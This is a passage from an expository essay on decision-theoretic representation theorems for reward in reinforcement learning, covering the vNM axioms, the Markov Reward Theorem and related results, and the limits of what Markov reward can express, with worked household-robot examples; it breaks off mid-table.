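# What representation theorems for reward do and do not show about AI alignment

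## Rewards, preferences and the idea of a representation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns to act by trial and error, guided by a reward, which is a single number it receives at each step. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all "goals and purposes" can be well understood as maximizing the expected sum of these rewards.

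*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets the hypothesis beside a definition by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who called intelligence the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If Sutton and McCarthy are both correct, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. Since 2019, several theorems have stated exactly which goals fit the hypothesis. People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have also drawn conclusions about advanced AI from older theorems of the same family. All of these are representation theorems, a kind of result from decision theory, and reading them takes some vocabulary from both decision theory and reinforcement learning.

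### Agent, environment and reward

When a robot vacuum cleaner has an evening to clean a living room, the agent is the program that chooses what the robot does. The environment is everything the program cannot change at will, including the carpet, the dirt, the cat and even the robot's own wheels and battery. At each step the agent receives an observation (the battery is at 30 per cent, the dirt sensor is on) and takes an action (sweep, or return to the dock). Its policy is the rule that determines its next action from the observations so far. An observation and the action that follows it form a transition, and a finite sequence of transitions forms a history.

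The designer then attaches a reward to each step. Suppose the robot earns +1 for each patch of dirt it picks up, −3 if the battery dies away from the dock, and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of these rewards, usually with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The same sum can be written as G = r₁ + γG′, where G′ is the return from the second step onwards. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum finite when the task never ends, if γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can also read γ as the chance that the interaction continues for another step.

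A robot with a low battery could follow either of two policies. Under the cautious policy, it sweeps one patch, returns to the dock, recharges and sweeps another patch, earning rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. Under the other policy, it keeps sweeping and earns 1 at each of the first two steps. At the third step, the battery dies (−3) or the robot sweeps one more patch (+1), with equal probability, and the run ends either way. The expected reward at that step is −1.

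| Discount factor | Expected return, cautious policy | Expected return, carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| γ = 0.9 | 1.73 | 1.09 |
| γ = 0.2 | 1.01 | 1.16 |

Heavy discounting reverses the order, so the policy that often strands the robot ranks higher. The discount is therefore part of the goal's definition, just as the rewards are.

Murphy points out that choosing a policy for its expected sum of rewards is an instance of maximising expected utility, an older principle studied in decision theory.

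### Preferences over lotteries

Decision theorists usually start with comparisons and introduce numbers later. They write A ≽ B when a person considers A at least as good as B. If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, the preference is strict (A ≻ B). If both hold, the person is indifferent (A ∼ B). A preference relation is the set of all these comparisons.

Work on reward compares histories, which here are complete records of an evening's cleaning. The environment and the policy may both be random, so a policy usually leads to a probability distribution over histories, called a lottery, rather than to one certain history. Comparing two policies therefore means comparing two lotteries. The probability of a history is the product, over all its steps, of the probability that the environment yields the observation at that step and the probability that the policy then picks the action. The expression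 pA + (1−p)B stands for the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise.

Bowling and colleagues take "goals and purposes" to mean a preference relation over such lotteries. Defined this way, a goal ranks histories without reference to the environment, though the environment limits which histories can happen.

### The four axioms

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions under which a person's preferences over lotteries behave like expected values. The usual modern version has four conditions, known as the vNM axioms, which apply to any lotteries A, B and C.

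- Completeness: A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. Asked to compare a clean kitchen with a clean hallway, the owner has an answer, even if the answer is that they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. An owner who ranks the kitchen above the hallway and the hallway above the stairs also ranks the kitchen above the stairs.
- Independence: for any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C. Someone who likes apples better than bananas would also rather toss a coin for "apple or chocolate" than an identical coin for "banana or chocolate".
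- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some p between 0 and 1, pA + (1−p)C ∼ B. Someone who crosses a road to pick up a ten-dollar note accepts a tiny chance of death for a modest gain.

Completeness is the easiest axiom to misread, because it allows indifference and rules out only having no judgement at all. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as virtues that some philosophers hold to be incomparable. How demanding the axiom is depends on what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) distinguishes two views. If preferences are just a record of what someone chooses, completeness holds automatically, since a person who must choose always chooses something. If they are judgements that explain choices, as most philosophers and decision theorists think, a person may well have no judgement about how two options compare. Transitivity has a more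 practical defence called the money pump, in which a series of trades leaves someone with cyclical preferences worse off by their own lights.

### The theorem, and a utility recovered from choices

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem runs as follows. A preference relation over lotteries satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, which assigns a real number to every lottery, such that

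A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and

u(p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …) = p₁u(h₁) + p₂u(h₂) + …

The second line means that the utility of a lottery is its expected utility, the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026), a short post on the forum LessWrong, highlights the surprising fact that one number per outcome is enough to encode every preference among the uncountably many lotteries over a given set of outcomes.

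A small example makes it clearer where the numbers come from. Suppose the owner of the vacuum cleaner cares about four outcomes:

- A, the floor is clean and the robot is in its dock;
- B, the floor is half clean and the robot is in its dock;
- C, the floor is untouched and the robot is in its dock;
- D, the robot is stranded under the sofa with a flat battery.

The owner's ranking is A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D. This gives the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them, so the values 4, 3, 2, 1 would fit, and so would 100, 3, 2, 1. To find the distances, we can use a method that Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and von Neumann and Morgenstern later took up. We set u(A) = 1 and u(D) = 0, then ask the owner what chance of A, with D as the alternative, would make a gamble exactly as good as having B for certain. If the answer is 0.9, then u(B) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If the answer to the same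 question about C is 0.6, then u(C) = 0.6.

These two answers settle comparisons that nobody has asked about. For example, the owner would prefer a half-clean floor for certain to a fair coin toss between a clean floor and an untouched one, because the half-clean floor has a utility of 0.9 and the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

The axioms give the same answer without any utilities. Independence lets us replace C in the coin toss with the gamble that the owner finds equally good, 0.6A + 0.4D. The coin toss then gives a 0.8 chance of A and a 0.2 chance of D. The half-clean floor is as good as a 0.9 chance of A and a 0.1 chance of D, so it is better, because it is equivalent to a higher chance of the best outcome. Continuity guaranteed that the break-even points existed, and completeness and transitivity put the results in a single order. An owner who gave these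 two answers and still preferred the coin toss would violate one of the axioms, and no function u would fit their preferences.

The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends was arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 10 and subtract 6, the four outcomes score 4, 3, 0 and −6. The coin toss now scores 2 and the half-clean floor 3, so the half-clean floor is still preferred. The theorem states that u is unique up to positive affine transformation, which means that any other function whose expected value represents the same preferences has the form au + b, with a greater than zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this to temperature, where one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. Changing the scale preserves the ratios between differences. On both of the owner's scales, going from an untouched floor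 to a half-clean one is worth three times as much as going from half clean to clean. But the change can move the zero point and reverse the sign of a utility. The stranded robot scores −6 only because the second scale puts the untouched floor at zero. The numbers also can't be used to compare two people, even two who agree on every choice, because each person's scale has its own zero and its own unit.

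Abel and Ho (2026) apply the point to reward in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. They argue that a reward of "7" means nothing by itself. Rewards and utilities are notation, and their content is the preferences they stand for.

The theorem holds in both directions, so preferences that break an axiom have no expected-utility representation. The best-known example is due to the economist Maurice Allais. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, one of a hundred numbered tickets will be drawn. Offered $2,400 for certain, or a gamble that pays nothing on one ticket, $2,500 on 33 tickets and $2,400 on the other 66, many people take the certain sum. If the prize on those 66 tickets is changed to nothing in both options, the choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, and many of the same people choose the $2,500. For a utility function to fit the first choice, 0.34u($2,400)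 must be greater than 0.33u($2,500) + 0.01u($0), and to fit the second it must be smaller, so no function fits both. Decision theorists still disagree about whether people who choose this way are making a mistake.

### Acting as if, and containing

A utility function u represents a preference relation if, for every pair of lotteries, the preferred one has the higher expected utility. An agent with those preferences acts as if it were maximising u. The theorem does not show how the preferences came about, or that the agent contains u, computes it, or was built from it.

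The vacuum cleaner could run on a fixed table of rules, with no measure of value anywhere in its memory. If the choices those rules produce happened to satisfy the four axioms, a utility function would still represent them, but an engineer who searched the memory would not find it there.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, draw the same distinction for human beings. They observe that representing a bank machine as a tireless human teller does not make it one. In another of their examples, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain action would put her there, yet he still prefers, and takes, the action that keeps her safe. Since his preferences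 have not changed, the theorem assigns him the same utilities as before, even though they no longer describe his desires.

Meacham and Weisberg argue that ruling out such a mind as impossible adds an assumption about how beliefs, desires and preferences are connected, and that this assumption needs its own defence. They think the defence fails for people. Their evidence concerns human psychology, so settling what goes on inside any particular machine would require studying that machine.

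Decision theorists accept the theorem but disagree about what utility is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some think it corresponds to a real quantity such as strength of desire, while others, including many contemporary economists, treat it as a convenient way to describe preferences.

The distinction is easy to miss in reinforcement learning, because designers do write down a reward function and train a system with it. Even so, there may be three different functions in the living room example: one that represents what the owner prefers, one that the designer wrote as a reward, and, if it exists, one that represents what the trained robot chooses. The theorem does not imply that any two of them are the same. It also does not provide a reward in Sutton's sense, because u scores whole histories. Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom to break that score down into a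 reward for each transition.

Three claims about AI lean on results of this kind.

- Any coherent goal is a reward to maximise.
- Scalar reward is enough, a claim whose best-known version is the "reward-is-enough" hypothesis that Silver and colleagues published in 2021.
- Advanced AI will act as an expected-utility maximiser.

Even where a suitable reward exists, three further questions remain.

- Can anyone learn what that reward is from the evidence available?
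- Is it safe to have a capable system maximise it?
- Does it match what the designers intend?

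## What the theorems about reward prove

Nobody can prove or refute Sutton's hypothesis until its words have exact meanings. Bowling and colleagues therefore begin with four assumptions, each expressing a phrase of the hypothesis mathematically. They then prove which preferences fit the hypothesis under that interpretation.

### Four assumptions about what the hypothesis means

The first assumption is that "goals and purposes" means, as before, a preference relation over lotteries. These lotteries are over finite histories that contain only the agent's own observations and actions. This restriction matters for safety because if the vacuum cleaner's sensors cannot detect a scratch on the floor, a goal of this kind cannot be about scratches themselves.

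An agent chooses a policy rather than a history, so the second assumption extends the ranking to policies. Let Dₙ(π) be the lottery over n-step histories that policy π produces in a given environment. Policy π₁ is at least as good as π₂ if Dₙ(π₁) ≽ Dₙ(π₂) for every n from some point on. A robot that spends its first ten minutes charging may do worse at first than one that starts sweeping at once, but it still counts as better if it later overtakes the other for good. The rule applies both to tasks with a deadline and to tasks that never end.

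Abel and Ho describe this rule as natural but "just one choice" among several, and it leaves some pairs of policies unranked. Suppose one policy's running total of reward alternates between 2 and 0 forever, while another's stays at 1. Neither stays ahead permanently, so under this rule neither is at least as good as the other, even though the preferences over histories are complete.

The third assumption concerns the "cumulative sum". Bowling and colleagues attach two numbers to each transition t, a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1. Whereas the robot's return in the earlier example used one discount for the whole task, here each transition has its own. The value of a policy after n steps is

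Vₙ(π) = E[r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …], up to the nth transition,

where E stands for the expected value. One policy is at least as good as another, as far as reward goes, if its value is at least as high from some n onwards.

This formula covers several versions of reinforcement learning. A constant discount below 1 gives the standard discounted sum. A discount of 0 on a transition that ends a task, such as the robot's return to the dock for the night, excludes all later rewards from the sum. A discount of 1 everywhere gives an undiscounted total, and a policy that gets more reward per step in the long run will eventually have the larger total and keep it.

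The last assumption defines what it means for a goal to be "well thought of" as reward. For any preference relation, there must be some r and γ that rank the policies exactly as that relation does. A reward that picks out the best policy but misorders the others does not meet this standard.

### A reward from the vNM axioms alone

If the reward may depend on the whole history, the four vNM axioms are already enough. They guarantee a utility u for every history. Write h·t for the history h followed by the transition t, and define the reward for t as the utility it adds:

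r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Adding up these rewards along a history of three transitions gives

[u(t₁) − u(ε)] + [u(t₁·t₂) − u(t₁)] + [u(t₁·t₂·t₃) − u(t₁·t₂)] = u(t₁·t₂·t₃) − u(ε),

where ε is the empty history, before anything has happened. All the middle terms cancel. Since the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, we can set u(ε) = 0, and the rewards then add up to the utility of the whole history. Bowling and colleagues call this version of the hypothesis trivially true, because the reward merely pays out the utility in instalments.

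The drawback is that computing r(t; h) requires a complete record of h. Bowling and colleagues note that a bounded agent, or a bounded observer who supplies the reward, may be unable to keep one. The number of values to specify also grows quickly. With only two kinds of transition, there are 1,048,576 different histories of twenty steps, and each could have a utility unrelated to the rest.

A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest transition, would need just two rewards and two discounts for the same task. Abel and Ho point out that Markov rewards also work with dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by solving its last steps first, so they fit a wide variety of planning and learning algorithms. However, a Markov reward requires the fifth axiom.

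### Temporal γ-indifference

Preferences can express how much better one thing is than another, even before anyone introduces numbers. Suppose an owner prefers A to B by exactly as much as C to D. In terms of utility,

u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D).

If we move the negative terms across and halve both sides, we get

½u(A) + ½u(D) = ½u(B) + ½u(C).

Each side is now the expected utility of a coin toss, so the owner can show that the two gaps are equal by being indifferent between the tosses: ½A + ½D ∼ ½B + ½C. With a biased coin, the owner can show that one gap is some multiple of another.

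The new axiom uses this device to compare the future with and without an extra step in front of it. Write t·A for the lottery A with the transition t placed before each of its histories. Temporal γ-indifference requires that each transition t has a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B,

(t·A with probability p, B otherwise) ∼ (t·B with probability p, A otherwise), where p = 1/(1 + γ(t)).

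Given the vNM axioms, this amounts to

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

Putting t in front of two possible futures multiplies the gap between them by γ(t), whichever two futures we pick.

When γ(t) = 1, the coin is fair. The agent will get one of two futures, one of which would be delayed by a transition t, and it is indifferent to which one is delayed, even if it much prefers one future to the other. When γ(t) = 0, all futures that follow t are equally good. The axiom excludes any goal under which a transition shrinks some gaps in value between futures more than others, widens them, or makes the better future the worse one.

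### The theorem and its proof

The Markov Reward Theorem of Bowling and colleagues states that a preference relation satisfies the four vNM axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ, each depending only on the transition, such that expected utility represents the preferences and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with u(ε) = 0.

The proof from the axioms to the reward takes four steps.

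1. The vNM theorem supplies a utility u, and we shift its scale so that u(ε) = 0.
2. We define the reward of a transition as the utility of the history that contains nothing else: r(t) = u(t).
3. We apply temporal γ-indifference with A = h and B = ε. The agent is then indifferent between t·h with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and nothing otherwise, and t alone with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and h otherwise.
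4. Indifferent lotteries have equal expected utility. Multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t) gives u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h). Since u(ε) = 0 and u(t) = r(t), this is the equation in the theorem.

Conversely, suppose the equation holds. Then u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) equals r(t) for every lottery A, so it has the same value for any two lotteries A and B. Rearranging that equality gives temporal γ-indifference, and the vNM axioms follow because expected utility represents the preferences.

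Applying the equation repeatedly turns u(t₁·t₂·t₃) into r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃), the discounted sum from the third assumption. The utility of the lottery Dₙ(π) therefore equals Vₙ(π), so the goal and the reward rank all policies the same way. The equation also simplifies the reward that depended on the whole history. When the axiom holds, appending t to h adds r(t) multiplied by the discounts of the transitions in h, so the past can change only the weight of the new reward.

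The reward is unique up to a positive scale factor. Doubling every reward preserves the preferences it represents, but adding 1 to every reward can change them, because it favours long histories over short ones.

For an example with numbers, let a be the transition in which the vacuum cleaner does the hallway and b the one in which it does the kitchen. The rewards are r(a) = 1 and r(b) = 3, and both transitions have a discount of 0.5. Then

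u(a·b) = 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5

u(b·a) = 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5

so the owner wants the kitchen done first. To check the axiom for the transition a, take the futures b and a. The probability p is 1/1.5, or two thirds. The first lottery gives a·b with probability ⅔ and a otherwise, and its expected utility is ⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ × 1 = 2. The second gives a·a, which has a utility of 1.5, with probability ⅔ and b otherwise. Its expected utility is ⅔ × 1.5 + ⅓ × 3 = 2. The owner is indifferent, as the axiom requires.

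Suppose the owner changes one judgement and values two passes over the hallway at 1.8 instead of 1.5. Cleaning the hallway first multiplies the gap between "kitchen next" and "nothing next" by 0.5, from 3 to 1.5, but multiplies the gap between "hallway again" and "nothing next" by 0.8, from 1 to 0.8. No single γ(a) fits both factors, so no Markov reward represents these preferences, although they satisfy every vNM axiom.

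### Exactly one cup of coffee

A more familiar goal fails more badly. Suppose an office wants its coffee machine to make exactly one cup. Let c be the transition in which the machine makes a cup, and give a history a utility of 1 if it contains c exactly once and 0 otherwise. The office ranks lotteries by expected utility, which here is the probability of getting exactly one cup, so its preferences satisfy the four vNM axioms.

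The theorem's equation requires r(c) = u(c) = 1. For two cups it requires

u(c·c) = r(c) + γ(c)u(c), or 0 = 1 + γ(c),

so γ(c) would have to be −1, which is outside the permitted range. Nor would it help to permit negative discounts. The equation gives a third cup u(c·c·c) = 1 + γ(c) × 0 = 1, whatever the discount is, and the office values three cups at 0. One can also see the problem without any arithmetic. The office prefers a cup to no cup, but once a cup is in front of both options it prefers no further cup. The transition c has reversed the ranking of the futures that follow it.

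The four assumptions' version of the reward hypothesis requires a Markov reward for every preference relation. The coffee goal has none, so that version is false if read literally. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) nevertheless describes the hypothesis as "axiomatically settled" by the theorem. That description is fair if it means we know which preferences have a Markov reward. Bowling and colleagues say they offer neither a simple affirmation nor a refutation of the hypothesis.

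The failure also depends on requiring the reward to work in every environment. If the machine has beans for only one cup, a reward of +1 per cup ranks all policies just as the office does, because no policy can produce a second cup. The five axioms apply to all lotteries over histories, including those that a particular environment rules out, so a goal that violates them may still have a Markov reward that works in that environment.

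### Repairing the goal with memory

A better remedy for the coffee machine is to have each transition also record whether the machine had already made zero cups, one cup or more than one. Without discounting, rewards of +1 for the first cup, −1 for the second and 0 for any later cup then add up to the right utility. These are the same rewards that r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h) assigns, but they depend on only a small part of the history.

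Even a single remembered bit, which records whether there has been a cup yet, is enough if the discount can also vary. The first cup earns +1 with a discount of 1. Any later cup earns −1 with a discount of 0, so nothing after it counts, including further penalties.

Once transitions include this record, some sequences of them are impossible. For example, a "first cup" cannot follow another "first cup". The fifth axiom as written also applies to these impossible sequences. Bowling and colleagues expect that a variant of the axiom, restricted to sequences that the memory device can produce, would cover goals of this kind, but they only sketch it.

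Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, gives a general method for finding how much memory a goal needs. The method puts two histories in the same group if they end in the same environment state and the agent would rank all future policies the same way after either of them. It then treats each group as a state, so the agent's preferences about the future depend only on the current state. The coffee goal gives three groups. When no cups have been made, people in the office want one more; when one has been made, they want no more; after two, they no longer care.

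Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, studies a similar construction for consumers whose tastes depend on their past, for instance through habit. Haskell merges histories that share a current state and remain equally good whenever both continue in the same way, and proves that, under certain conditions, no smaller memory is enough to evaluate those preferences step by step.

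But the smallest sufficient memory may be very large. An office that wants equal numbers of coffees and teas needs a running count of the difference, which has no upper limit. Pitis notes that the number of groups can be uncountable even when the original environment has finitely many states. So a goal that meets the vNM axioms can always have a reward, but that reward may need anything from one bit of memory to a record of the entire past.

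### Related theorems

According to Bowling and colleagues, Pitis was the first to analyse the standard objectives of reinforcement learning using decision theory. He concludes that a rational agent's preferences need not fit the usual model, in which one fixed discount below 1 applies at every step.

Pitis has the agent compare prospects, each consisting of a starting state and a policy to follow from there. He prefers these to completed histories because a history leaves out risks that did not materialise. If a robot drove along the top of the stairs and happened not to fall, anyone judging the run from its history would have to decide whether the near miss counts and what the robot would have done after a fall.

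He assumes that preferences over prospects do not depend on the time or on the earlier history, and adds three axioms to the four of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Two policies that generate the same process from a state are equally good there. The agent's ranking of plans before it takes an action agrees with its ranking just after, while the outcome of the action is still uncertain. And if the agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, the utility approaches that of the first policy as n grows. From these he derives

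U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)],

where the agent takes action a in state s, arrives in state s′ and follows policy Π from then on. The multiplier Γ depends on both the state and the action. It must be positive, but it can exceed 1 as long as discounting prevails in the long run.

Pitis's Cliff Example shows why a fixed discount is too restrictive. An agent walks forever along a cliff on one of three parallel paths, and it can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. Pitis also assigns utilities to several routes that start higher and end on the low path. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the low path and these routes give the high path a value of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. He proves that no fixed discount from 0 up to 1 can represent all these utilities with one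 state for each path, although the utilities violate none of his axioms.

A fixed discount can still get the best policy right. Pitis shows that for any γ from 0 up to 1 there is exactly one reward function whose optimal values match the true utilities. It is

R(s, a) = U\*(s, a) − γE[U\*(s′)],

where U\* is the utility of behaving optimally from then on. The trouble is that this reward can misorder the policies below the best one, as it does on the cliff. Pitis considers this potentially serious, because an agent may never find the optimal policy, and it will then be choosing among policies that the reward ranks wrongly.

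Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, reach a similar equation with a single extra axiom. They work with trajectories, which are histories that record the environment's states, and assume that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Under their axiom, memorylessness, a shared past never changes how two futures compare. An agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers t·A to t·B, where t is the shared past.

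The proof rests on the fact that a utility scale leaves only its zero and its unit open. If an agent ranks futures in the same way whether or not t comes first, then u(A) and u(t·A) are two utility scales for the same preferences. They can differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit differ, so

u(t·A) = r(t) + m(t)u(A), with m(t) greater than 0.

The shift between the two scales is the reward, and the change of unit multiplies the value of everything that follows. Pitis uses the same argument for his own equation.

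Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, to recover the plain sum of rewards in Sutton's hypothesis. Additivity forces every multiplier to be 1. They admit that the axiom is hard to interpret and suggest looking at one of its consequences: when some parts of a trajectory are already fixed, the agent can ignore them and optimise each remaining part independently. A still stronger axiom makes only the start and end states count, as in chess or freestyle swimming but not in gymnastics or diving, where how the athlete performs matters too. The utility of a trajectory is then the score of its last state minus the score of its first.

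| Theorem | What the agent compares | Extra conditions | Multiplier on the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis | Starting states paired with policies | Three axioms, plus independence of time and history | Positive, can exceed 1 |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, weaker form | Trajectories | Memorylessness | Positive, can exceed 1 |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, stronger form | Trajectories | Additivity | Always 1 |
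| Bowling and colleagues | Histories of observations and actions | Temporal γ-indifference | From 0 to 1 |

The differences in the last column affect which goals qualify. For example, a gardener might count every later harvest double once the soil has fertiliser. The fertilising step then has a multiplier of 2, which memorylessness allows but the range of γ in the Markov Reward Theorem does not. The theorem does allow a multiplier of 0, which means nothing after that step counts, but memorylessness rules it out.

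Bowling and colleagues state that, given the vNM axioms, temporal γ-indifference is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any non-negative number. The equivalence requires γ(t) to be positive, as their proof assumes. If γ(t) is 0, an agent that prefers A to B is indifferent between t·A and t·B, which memorylessness forbids. They also show that their axiom is equivalent to additivity when the discount is fixed at 1.

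All these results concern goals that rank every alternative. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that a suitable reward also always exists when a goal only names one policy to follow, provided that policy picks a definite action in each state. The reward gives +1 when the agent takes the named action and −1 when it does not. This reward doesn't help someone who does not already know what the agent should do.

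### From the agent's goals to a designer's

So far, the preferences and the reward have both concerned the agent's own observations. In practice, a person usually has the goal and a separate system does the learning. Bowling and colleagues call the person's goals objective and the agent's own goals subjective.

The extension is short because the theorem does not depend on what a transition contains. We replace the agent's observations and actions with the stream of the designer's observations, which can include the agent's actions and things the agent does not see. If the designer's preferences over lotteries of these histories satisfy the five axioms, there is a reward r and a discount γ for each of the designer's observations. The owner of the vacuum cleaner, who can see the whole floor, can thus reward the robot for results that its sensors miss.

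Bowling and colleagues have the designer multiply each reward by the discounts so far, rather than send the agent rewards and discounts separately. The agent then receives one number at each step and only has to add. In the cleaning example, where the hallway earns 1, the kitchen earns 3 and the discount is 0.5, a robot that cleans the hallway first receives 1 and then 1.5, while one that cleans the kitchen first receives 3 and then 0.5. The totals are 2.5 and 3.5, as before. The designer must keep track of the discounts so far, because the kitchen is worth 3 if the robot cleans it first and 1.5 if it cleans it second.

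The same arrangement lets the designer supply the memory that a goal needs. A person who counts cups can send the coffee machine +1 for the first and −1 for the second, even if the machine observes the same thing both times. The machine still has to act on those rewards. In the theorem, a policy can use everything the agent has observed so far, so it can make one cup and stop. A program that uses only its latest observation can't reliably do this if that observation is the same before and after the first cup.

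## The claim that any coherent goal is a reward to maximise

One can set out this claim as a short argument.

1. A goal is a preference relation.
2. If the goal is coherent, the preference relation obeys the axioms.
3. Preferences that obey the axioms have a reward that represents them.
4. So any coherent goal is a reward to maximise.

Line 3 is a theorem. The argument therefore depends on what a goal is and on what makes a goal coherent.

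### Two meanings of "coherent"

If "coherent" means "obeys all five axioms", line 2 is true by definition and the claim only repeats the Markov Reward Theorem. The office that wants exactly one cup of coffee then has an incoherent goal, even though the people who work there know what they want and can rank every outcome.

More often, people call a goal incoherent when it defeats itself, as cyclical preferences do when they expose someone to a money pump. Philosophers dispute whether avoiding self-defeat requires all four vNM axioms, but even if it does, the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, does not follow. Preferences that satisfy the four axioms have a utility function, and an agent that trades only when the trade raises its expected utility can't end up with something it likes less than what it started with. This is true of every utility function, including the office's. Temporal γ-indifference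 concerns how the utility of a history changes when we put another step in front of it.

An agent with a utility over whole histories can keep to its plans without the fifth axiom, provided it remembers what has happened so far. As an example of an abandoned plan, Bowling and colleagues describe someone who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but takes the $100 when the hundredth day arrives. Their condition of sequential consistency excludes such reversals. If an agent prefers one continuation of a history to another once that history has happened, then while the history was only a possibility, it must also have preferred a plan with the first continuation to an otherwise identical plan with the second. They point out that this condition already follows from independence. The two plans differ only in what happens after that history, and independence lets us ignore everything they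 share.

So if a coherent goal is one that does not defeat itself, coherence implies at most that the goal can be represented by a reward that may depend on the entire history. A Markov reward requires a further assumption about the structure of the goal, which a person can reject without making a mistake.

A different difficulty for line 2 is that people's choices regularly depart from the vNM model, as Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others found. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so a person with an orderly goal may still choose badly. This is a fair reply, but they add that their result depends on the assumption that all goals "can be rationally expressed". That assumption is line 2, so the theorem can't be evidence for it.

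### What a goal ranks

Line 1 does not specify what the preferences are about. Bowling and colleagues chose histories. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) begins with a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob, and can convey it only by choosing his rewards. The paper treats what a task is and whether reward can express it as separate questions.

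Defining a task only as something to achieve, such as reaching a certain square of a grid as quickly as possible, does not determine whether walking into another square that is on fire is worse than standing still. Abel and colleagues therefore studied three richer kinds of task.

- **A set of acceptable policies.** Alice divides all policies into good and bad. A reward expresses the task if the good policies all have the same value and every bad policy has a lower one. In a looser version, the good policies may differ in value as long as each beats every bad one.
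- **An ordering of policies.** Alice might pick out some excellent policies, some good ones and some to avoid at all costs.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** Alice ranks records of a fixed number of states and actions. She might want Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a nearer landmark within twenty.

The environment has finitely many states, Alice knows how it works, each policy picks a definite action in each state, and the reward must be Markov. Abel and colleagues proved that, for each kind of task, some environment has a task of that kind that no Markov reward expresses. Abel and Ho later restated the result informally, saying that every finite environment has a set of policies that no Markov reward expresses. This is too strong, because in an environment with one state and two actions, a reward can make either action best or make both equally good.

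Two small examples carry most of the proof's lesson, and they fail for different reasons.

### A state the agent never reaches

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner works in a hallway next to a nursery whose door is always shut. It could drive fast or slowly in either room. The owner accepts only the policy of driving fast in the hallway and slowly in the nursery. Abel and colleagues use a version of this case with two unnamed states.

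The owner's policy and a policy that drives fast in both rooms both start in the hallway and do the same thing there. Neither ever enters the nursery, so rewards for driving in the nursery don't affect either policy's value. The two policies therefore have the same value under every possible reward.

Bowling and colleagues say this example violates their second assumption, which ranks policies by the histories they produce. The two policies produce identical lotteries over histories, so the assumption ranks them equally. Pitis's 2019 axioms exclude the owner's preference in the same way. Memory does not help, because even a perfect record of the past would be the same under both policies.

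Bowling and colleagues also have a broader objection to defining goals by behaviour. If intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as McCarthy thought, then a goal that consists of a policy requires very little intelligence, because the agent only has to carry the policy out. This is a good reason not to treat every goal as a named policy, but it does not make the owner's preference incoherent. Someone can reasonably prefer a robot that would slow down near a baby to one that would not, even if no baby ever comes near it. If there is any chance that the nursery door will open, a penalty for driving fast in the nursery can express this preference, because the two policies then lead to different histories. Reward still cannot express a preference about how the robot would behave in a situation that has no chance of occurring.

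### A choice that depends on another choice

Now suppose the robot alternates between the hallway and the kitchen whatever it does, and can sweep or mop in each. The owner wants it to sweep one room and mop the other, but doesn't mind which is which.

Let H(sweep) be the total discounted reward that the robot collects in the hallway if it always sweeps there, and define H(mop), K(sweep) and K(mop) in the same way, with K for the kitchen. The four policies then have these values:

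| Hallway | Kitchen | Acceptable? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | Mop | Yes | H(sweep) + K(mop) |
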